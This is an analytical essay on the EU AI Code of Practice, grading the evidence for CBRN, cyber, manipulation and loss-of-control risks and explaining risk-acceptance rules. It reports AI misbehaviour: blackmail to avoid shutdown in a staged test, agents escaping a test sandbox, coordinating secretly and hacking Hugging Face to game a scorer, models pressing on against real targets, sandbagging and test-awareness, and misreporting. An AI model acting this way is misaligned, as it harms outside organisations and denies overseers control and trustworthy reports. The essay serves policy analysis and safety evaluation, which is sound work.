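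Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. He objected to the Code as a whole, not to a particular risk on the list. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

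These companies have not promised to assess the four specified risks, but they may find it hard to leave one out. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider outside the Code has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. If Meta, for example, had never examined loss of control, a gap analysis would reveal the omission. Meta would then have to persuade the Commission that the omission was reasonable, even though recital 110 of the Act mentions that risk.

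## Are the named harms speculative?

Hugging Face complained that loss of control was speculative and that scientists had no agreed tests for three of the four compulsory risks. Much of the best evidence on the four risks has appeared since then.

That evidence is of several kinds. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, even if nobody has used it to hurt anyone. A report of attempted misuse shows that somebody wants to cause harm, though the model may not have helped much. Actual harm is the strongest evidence, but everyone hopes the worst harms never happen.

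The grades below adapt the distinction EU judges drew in *Pfizer*. A risk is *hypothetical* if it rests on supposition alone, and *supported but uncertain* if researchers have evidence for only some of the steps that lead to harm. It is *already observed* if an AI model has contributed to real harm of that type, even on a much smaller scale than the drafters feared.

### CBRN weapons

Most of the public research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is about biology, since a pathogen can spread by itself and the materials needed to make one are easier to obtain than uranium. There is little public evidence on nuclear and radiological weapons.

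In 2025, models overtook specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, by Jasper Götting and colleagues, consists of questions about what to do when a virus experiment goes wrong. Virologists with internet access got about 22% of the questions in their own specialities right. OpenAI's o3 got about 44%, which was better than 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting.

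Beginners can apparently use that knowledge in work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

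Laboratory work is harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of language-model help with it. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading language models of the time without the usual safety filters, and the other half could not use any. Everyone could search the internet, but nobody received a protocol or help from another person.

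Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Anyone who thinks the biological risk is overblown can reasonably cite this result, but nine successes are too few to settle much. Even if AI had doubled a novice's chances, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more than half the time. The partial results suggest that AI helped somewhat. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group succeeded, and 69% of the AI group managed to grow cells, against 55% of the others. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for those models and those users. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube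 as their most helpful source.

AISI's findings sound more alarming. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, models make non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, and novices in AISI's studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI. This doesn't contradict the trial. Some participants in the trial succeeded without AI, so a novice's success with AI is little evidence that the AI helped unless a comparison group without it did worse.

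The trial's models are also about a year and a half old. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with software skills, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. One model also wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled pieces of DNA. Using a robot avoids the need for manual skill, though few novices own one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. It also cites work in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

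Evidence of attempted misuse is weaker. Elgan (2026), in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, cites an Anthropic misuse report as evidence that people have already tried to develop biological weapons with AI tools. The headline goes further than the article's examples, the first of which are about missiles. We can also learn little from an attempt about whether AI helped. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its 1993 attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo made nobody seriously ill.

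No publicly known CBRN attack has depended on an AI model. The biological part of this risk is *supported but uncertain*. Researchers have good evidence that models supply expert knowledge and help beginners plan, but weak evidence that they help beginners carry out the work. Trained biologists may matter more than beginners because they need less help, but the trials provide little evidence about them.

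### Cyber offence

Criminals and spies have already used AI models in cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, some of them in healthcare and the emergency services, and to threaten to publish it. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In November Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By its estimate the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and the model's output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work.

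Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. The company had no obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing, but the 80 to 90% figure makes its model look capable. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its claims.

Official tests provide more systematic evidence. According to AISI's trends report, the best models of 2023 could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience, and in 2025 models began to complete tasks that typically need more than ten years of it. AISI also tracks the length of the tasks a model can finish by itself, measured by the time a person would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the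 figure to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier rate. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends.

AISI says this trend is based on a narrow set of tasks, and a test may not include a security team trying to remove the intruder. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had such a team, without any human attacker directing them. Hugging Face concluded in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous AI attack tools are "no longer theoretical".

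This risk is *already observed*. It is less clear how much AI added to the damage in any particular case, because nobody can observe the same attack without AI. Extortion gangs were already successful before they had language models. In 2024 one of them stole the data of about 190 million people from an American health payments company, with no known help from AI. Nobody has documented an AI-enabled attack on the scale of a regional blackout, so that version of the risk is still *supported but uncertain*.

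### Harmful manipulation

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which *Science* published in December 2025. The experiments involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had not discussed the issue.

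When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the techniques that worked best, a conversation moved people by about 16 points on average. In the conversations they followed up, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Models persuaded mainly by producing many factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make the claims less accurate. The loss of accuracy matters most for the Code, which covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs, since changing someone's mind with true information is ordinary politics.

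Special training for persuasion could make a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger one. This finding is awkward for the Code because, if weak models can be this persuasive, the danger is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities.

It is unclear whether chatbot persuasion sways elections. In a *Nature* paper published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points. But people in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation, and most voters never seek out a debate with a chatbot. An opinion can also shift without changing a vote. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments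 on American general elections, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising was zero.

Zhongren Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the difficulty of reaching people, and estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaign methods. But they thought campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily.

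Some invented numbers show how much depends on reach. Suppose a chatbot changes the vote of 5% of the people who discuss the election with it, 40% of those changes last until polling day, and 2% of voters have such a conversation. The chatbot then changes

0.05 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.0004,

or one vote in 2,500. This would almost never matter, although George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million in 2000. If 30% of voters talked to the same chatbot, it would change 0.6% of votes, enough to decide quite a few close elections. The sum assumes that all the persuasion goes in one direction. Rival campaigns with rival chatbots would cancel some of it out.

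People have already tried to use AI models to influence others covertly. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that five covert influence campaigns, including some from Russia and China, had used its models, but found that none had gained much of an audience. A year later, moderators of a debating forum on Reddit revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months. Some of the accounts posed as trauma counsellors or abuse survivors.

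Harmful manipulation is *supported but uncertain*. Models' ability to shift opinions is about as well established as anything in this field, but nobody has shown that a model changed the result of an election. This would be hard to show even if it happened, because voters can't reliably say what persuaded them.

### Loss of control

Until 2026, most of the evidence for this risk came from staged tests. In June 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email, where they could discover that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. The researchers had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the test showed what a model could do under pressure but gave very little evidence of how often this would happen in normal use.

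In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. The models got out and, between 9 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of this, and the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

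METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's request and identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages through an unapproved channel. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 of them joined the attack, though news reports often described a single rogue agent. In early July, OpenAI staff erased the agents' messages when they rebuilt an internal service that had crashed, without realising what the agents had been using it for. Within days the agents had set up a new channel.

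They were trying to do well in the test. Most of them already had the answers but believed that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for information on how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The damage was real but limited. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the models had also entered four accounts on other companies' services. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed. The agents ran all their destructive cloud commands in a mode that only simulates the result. They gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but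 OpenAI's customers lost no data.

The slow response is perhaps more worrying than the damage. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models only on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, with the earliest incident in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. The models mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

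The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7, which obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. It eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. The second model, Mythos 5, published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security firm, and used that firm's credentials to go further. The third, an internal research model, broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautiously noted that the newest model had behaved best, though three cases are too few to establish a trend.

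Experts disagree about what to call these incidents. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denied that OpenAI's agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's goals don't match its developers' goals. One of the independent investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the OpenAI incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

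The Code's definition is met when people can't reliably direct a model, so it doesn't matter that, as Woodward rightly says, the agents showed no sign of rebellion. OpenAI plainly failed to direct its agents, and some agents' reasoning included the point that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised. OpenAI could still shut them down, and did so once it knew, but for more than a week nobody there knew there was anything to stop. Anthropic's cases fit the definition less well, because false instructions explain much of what its models did, though they don't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued.

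A temporary and limited loss of control is therefore *already observed*, and it happened to the company that had called the risk speculative. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both developers for information. Permanent loss of control, in which people want to stop a model and can't, is supported but uncertain. The incidents are evidence of some of the steps towards it, such as escaping a test environment, coordinating with other agents and hiding the traces. Outside staged tests, no agent is known to have resisted a determined attempt to shut it down.

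### Should the law wait for better evidence?

A grade such as "supported but uncertain" doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that nobody can say how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A forecaster can derive a probability from past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. There are no past cases of AI wiping out a species, and no theory like the physics that lets astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In one large forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not base policy on such numbers.

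Forecasts of smaller disasters are also hard to check against outcomes. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic is about 3% at the lower rate and about 14% at the higher. The next decade will probably pass without one at either rate, so its absence would barely help show which estimate was right.

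Better experiments can at least narrow the range of risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results of the 2025 laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. But forecasters who have read each other's answers may converge without becoming more accurate.

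An unreliable risk estimate is a bigger problem when justifying a ban than when justifying a safety test, which may be justified whether the risk is 1% or 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to drastic restrictions and favour policies that reduce the uncertainty or make society more resilient, whatever the true risk is.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, supports using evidence but argues that requiring a high standard of proof before any regulation leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Companies choose which of their findings to publish. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and harms that have already happened attract more study than those that haven't. The paper compares this with tobacco, where manufacturers spent decades asking for more proof that smoking was dangerous while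 keeping much of their own research private.

The weakness of the tobacco comparison is that smoking really was dangerous, while some early warnings turn out to be wrong. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused tumours in rats, and Congress required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the mechanism causing the tumours in rats did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

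Casper and colleagues have a good answer to this, because most of the policies they recommend would produce evidence. These policies include risk assessments, incident reports and independent testing, much of which Article 55 and the Code already require. Such rules are useful even if the danger turns out to be small, because people would learn that from the evidence.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reached similar recommendations in *Science* in 2025, starting from the view that good policy depends on good evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more openness about safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also stressed that policymakers have to decide what counts as credible evidence. Narayanan is a co-author, so the two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. People still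 disagree about how far a government should go beyond gathering evidence while the evidence is incomplete.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help write, calls this the "evidence dilemma". In the February 2026 edition, the experts warn that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Some companies have already faced this choice, and the same edition notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

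The dilemma is less severe for reversible measures. Legislators can repeal a useless testing requirement, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. A company can also resume a delayed release, though it may have lost customers in the meantime.

Anthropic's three break-ins also weaken the case for waiting, because they suggest that evidence often won't emerge unless someone looks for it. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic began looking for them only in late July, after a competitor's public embarrassment. By the time it published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

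## How must a provider decide that a risk is acceptable when data are scarce?

A provider whose tests find partial evidence that its model is dangerous still has to decide whether to release it. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but sets no limit on how much risk may remain. Under the Code, which sets no limit either, a signatory analyses every risk on its list, including the four specified ones, and compares the results with criteria it wrote beforehand. It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

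The provider must complete the whole procedure at least once before release, and again when something seriously undermines its earlier conclusion. During development it can use quicker tests at points it chose in advance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, includes such a test each time the effective training compute doubles.

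### Collecting the evidence

Under Measure 3.1 of the European Commission's Code, a signatory first gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model. Besides searching the literature and incident records, it can interview experts, check training data for signs of tampering, or consult people the model might affect. It should use what it learns to design its tests. If virologists say that most beginners fail at a particular laboratory step, a test that omits it reveals little about the risk.

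Measure 3.2 requires the tests to be "at least state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, meaning beyond the methods that providers of such models generally accept as best. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one. EU product liability law treats manufacturers in much the same way.

Part of the testing must be open-ended, meaning that testers explore the model without a fixed list of questions and look for unexpected behaviour. A fixed test measures only what its designers thought of. For example, a test that counts how many computers a model can break into would not record that the agents had also set up a private message channel, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

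Appendix 3 sets the quality standard for tests, which must measure accurately, predict how the model behaves outside the test, and give consistent results when repeated. Testers must also make a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. They must put in at least as much effort as attackers would in the relevant scenario, and give the model the tools that customers are likely to connect to it. Where appropriate, they work with a version that has few or no safeguards. The appendix gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and methods.

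### Why a low score is hard to interpret

A model's failure at a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model lacks the ability to do it, since it may also have failed because the testers used it badly or because it refused to help.

According to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, OpenAI counted each refusal as a success when it tested GPT-6 Astra, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, refuses 15 and fails the rest. It scores 30% if refusals count as failures and 45% if they count as successes, so whether it exceeds a provider's 40% limit depends on the scoring rule. Martino Lena considers OpenAI's more cautious rule defensible, but points out that OpenAI's report presents it as a technical detail when it is a choice about which error to prefer.

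If a model behaves well only when it recognises signs of a test, its good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it will behave in real use.

Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful tendency. A harmless model always passes their test, and a harmful one that can't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is harmful falls to

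(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2%.

Suppose a harmful model recognises the test 75% of the time and then behaves perfectly. It passes in 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 80% of cases, and the same calculation now gives about an 8% probability that a model that passes is harmful. A pass should therefore barely change the testers' estimate, even though they have done just as much work.

The Code requires signatories to minimise this kind of deception, including "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. One way to catch it is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this method is becoming less effective. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The institute does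 not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

Capability tests also do not establish how a model tends to behave. The Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes combining capability measures with safety benchmarks, but describes those benchmarks as still in development. For now, providers often have to rely on tests that experts would like to improve.

### Modelling the risk and estimating it

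Under Measure 3.3, the signatory uses its evidence to trace the ways a harm could happen. For instance, the scenario of a gang attacking city water systems is a series of steps, so the signatory can work out which steps its model would make easier and which missing data matter most.

Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm. The Code accepts a numerical estimate, such as a percentage range with an amount of damage in euros, but also a verbal one, such as a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or a single word like "moderate".

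That flexibility is sensible where there are no past cases to count. A provider that estimated the risk of loss of control at "0.37% a year" would mostly be reporting one team's guess, with a precision nobody could justify. But companies may use the same word for different levels of risk, so what one calls "moderate" another may call "high". Words are also hard to add up. This matters because a signatory must judge the overall systemic risk from its model as well as each risk separately, and the Code doesn't explain how to combine, for example, two "moderate" risks and a "low" one.

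The different formats also make supervision harder. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by a British research organisation, finds that companies use different methods, comparison groups and reporting formats for biological risks, so outsiders can't easily compare their results. A provider can reduce the problem by explaining what its terms mean. For example, it could define a "moderate" risk as "we would be surprised, but not astonished, if this happened within five years", which is still vague but specific enough for a reader to disagree with.

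### Watching the model after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to keep collecting evidence once people are using the model, to check whether a risk that seemed acceptable before release still is. They might gather users' complaints, search public forums for signs of misuse, or pay people who find flaws.

A signatory must also give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. These evaluators could find problems that the signatory's staff missed or had little wish to find.

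New evidence can also come from another company. A signatory must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. One of the Code's examples is a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, so the Hugging Face break-in probably gave several of OpenAI's competitors such grounds. Even without new evidence, a signatory generally has to send an update at least every six months for its most capable models.

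### Tiers

A signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing its evidence with systemic risk tiers. Measure 4.1 requires these tiers to be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities, though a signatory may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a signatory whose model has reached the top tier must add a higher one.

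A signatory must use tiers for the four specified risks, but may use different criteria for other risks that tiers don't suit. For example, it would be hard to define a level of ability at which a model starts to threaten media pluralism.

In METR's template, a model reaches a cyber-offence tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company must then protect the model's weights against most malicious attackers and check customers' identities before they can use the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR stresses that this is only an illustration and doesn't believe the template as a whole reduces risks to acceptable levels.

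The company's framework sets out the safeguards the company would need at each tier. Reaching a tier therefore doesn't ban a model, but whether its risk is acceptable may depend on those safeguards.

When there is no record of harm, capabilities are a convenient basis for tiers because testers can measure what a model does today but not how many attacks it will cause. But the link between capability and harm is an assumption. Someone at the company has decided that eight-hour hacking tasks matter and that four-hour tasks matter less or not at all.

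### The safety margin

When a signatory compares a test score with a tier, it must add a safety margin to allow for possible errors in the score and later changes. Measure 4.1 lists three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the test, the test may have understated its abilities, and the safeguards may prove weaker than expected.

The Code gives no formula, but a simple case shows how a margin can work. Suppose a provider's tier starts at 50% on a test of dangerous biology tasks, and its new model scores 38%. In the past, the provider's tests understated its models' abilities by 10 points, which it discovered when outsiders got better results from them. It also expects 5 points of improvement after release, as customers connect the model to better tools. The adjusted score is

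38 + 10 + 5 = 53%.

The provider must treat the tier as reached and apply the safeguards it has planned for that tier, even though the model never scored 50%. It could get the same result by lowering the tier by 15 points and treating any score of 35% or more as a warning.

Whether the risk counts as acceptable depends heavily on how the provider uses its past test errors. Suppose the 10 points are the average error from four earlier tests, which understated ability by 4, 8, 12 and 16 points. If the provider uses the average, a model that scores 33% has an adjusted score of 48% and stays below the tier. If it uses the largest error, the adjusted score is 54% and the model reaches the tier. The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk", so a provider should lean towards the larger figure if the harm would be irreversible and the extra safeguards would be a small burden compared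 with the harm they might prevent.

Chance is another source of error. On a test of only 100 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 38% could easily score from about 28% to 48%. With 1,000 tasks, the range shrinks to about 35% to 41%. Chance can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is, whereas poor elicitation nearly always makes it look weaker. A provider can also reduce the error from chance fairly easily by adding tasks, provided they are as good as the first hundred.

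Small errors in estimates matter most for safeguards. If filters stop 95% of dangerous requests in testing, 50 out of 1,000 attempts succeed. If attackers then learn a trick that lowers the figure to 90%, 100 succeed, which is twice as many. Appendix 3.3 therefore requires signatories to test their safeguards against people trying to defeat them, and to consider how likely the safeguards are to weaken.

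A margin is harder to apply to a verbal estimate. The obvious method is to move up one step when the evidence is poor, treating a "moderate" risk as "high", but that is a coarse adjustment on a four-step scale.

Whatever method it uses, the provider should keep the margin separate from the estimate so that the same uncertainty isn't counted twice. Signatories must give the AI Office details of their margins, which makes double counting easier to spot.

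### The decision to proceed

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. A lack of proof that they are unacceptable is not enough. If the results are inconclusive, the signatory has to get better evidence, add safeguards, or show that its safety margin is wide enough to cover what it doesn't know.

The rule covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so a company might have to pause training or stop its own staff from using the model. A model can do damage before release. For example, OpenAI had not released the research model that did most of the hacking in July 2026.

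The provider must also act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable. It then takes the necessary measures, which can include withholding the model, limiting who may use it, or recalling it after release. It also adds safeguards and repeats the risk identification, the analysis and the decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. It must describe how it made the decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company might accept a cyber risk because customers can reach the model only through its own servers, where it can block suspicious requests. That justification would no longer hold if someone stole the model's weights, so the company should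 list weight theft as one of the conditions.

The full report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so officials can see some of what the model did. The signatory doesn't need the Office's permission to release the model, but it must submit the report by the time of release. A signatory acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report with the justification.

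### When a provider may do less

In Recital (a) of the Code, signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with something less advanced. This means that a less advanced method is good enough only if it conclusively rules out the risk. For example, if a model can't answer basic questions about chemistry even with expert help, its provider should not need a two-month laboratory trial to show that it can't guide someone through making nerve gas. The phrase doesn't require a provider to conclusively rule out every risk before release.

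This rule and the one in *Pfizer* both favour caution when the evidence is incomplete. The authorities in *Pfizer* could act against a risk without conclusive evidence that it was real, while a company here may take a shortcut only if it has conclusive evidence that a risk is absent.

The regime for "similarly safe or safer models" is lighter. A signatory can compare a new model with a "safe reference model" that it knows well. The new model qualifies for a given risk if it scores no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and if the provider foresees no materially different scenario and knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The provider then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider doesn't need to make the six-monthly updates either.

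A reference model must normally have gone through the full procedure. However, a model that reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve if the provider has no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. Under this exception, a lack of evidence favours the provider, the opposite of its effect under recital (a). The exception is practical because months of public use provide some evidence, and repeating every test for each small variant of an old model would waste testers' time. The case for it is weaker for rare disasters, because a few months without an incident provide little evidence about something that might happen once in fifty years.

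Small increases in capability could also add up over successive comparisons. Suppose a provider treats a one-point increase as negligible and releases ten models in a row, comparing each with the one before. The last could be nine points more capable than the first, even though the provider treated every increase as negligible. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty in these comparisons, but doesn't expressly rule this out. A careful provider would keep comparing new models with the original. If a reference model turns out to be less safe than the provider thought, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped, which is a long time for a model already in use.

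### When no outside evaluator is available

If a model doesn't qualify for the lighter regime, the signatory must have independent experts test it before release, in addition to its own staff. These experts must have no financial or managerial ties to the company, and must have considerable expertise in both the risk and model testing. Few organisations meet all these conditions for biology or loss of control. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises an AI Office workshop on the qualifications and independence that evaluators need.

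A signatory that can't find a suitable evaluator may still go ahead without one. It has to show that it began looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and that it promptly contacted any evaluators it had identified. It must also account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

In practice, this should mean a wider margin. If the adjusted score in the biology example had been 47% and the provider added 4 points because no independent party had checked its work, the score would rise to 51% and the model would reach the tier. The Code doesn't require a specific figure, so a provider could add half a point and claim to have complied, but it would then have to explain to the AI Office why it added so little for the lack of an outside check.

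### What companies have actually done

Anthropic made the best-known precautionary decision of this kind in May 2025, two months before the Code was ready. It released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed these safeguards. The company's rules required them if a model had reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not established that the model was far enough below it.

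Anthropic worried that the model might help people with only basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company did not claim to know that the model was risky, but "we can't rule it out". Anthropic added filters to block dangerous answers in this field, along with more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. The filters used somewhat more computing power and occasionally blocked harmless questions. These drawbacks are minor compared with a biological attack, so even a fairly small chance that the model was dangerous could justify them.

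Anthropic found this approach harder to sustain as models improved. Its original policy committed the company to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

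Another reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. They passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that it was high. Longer studies didn't resolve the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the results came in. Anthropic added safeguards despite the doubt, but it found that uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading governments and competitors to act too.

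The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds regular public reports on risk. The Code still applies to Anthropic as a signatory, so the company may not proceed with a model unless it judges the systemic risks acceptable, whatever its competitors are doing.

OpenAI confirmed that in September 2026 it went further than adding safeguards and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One concerned whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other concerned how it reported what it had done during a task.

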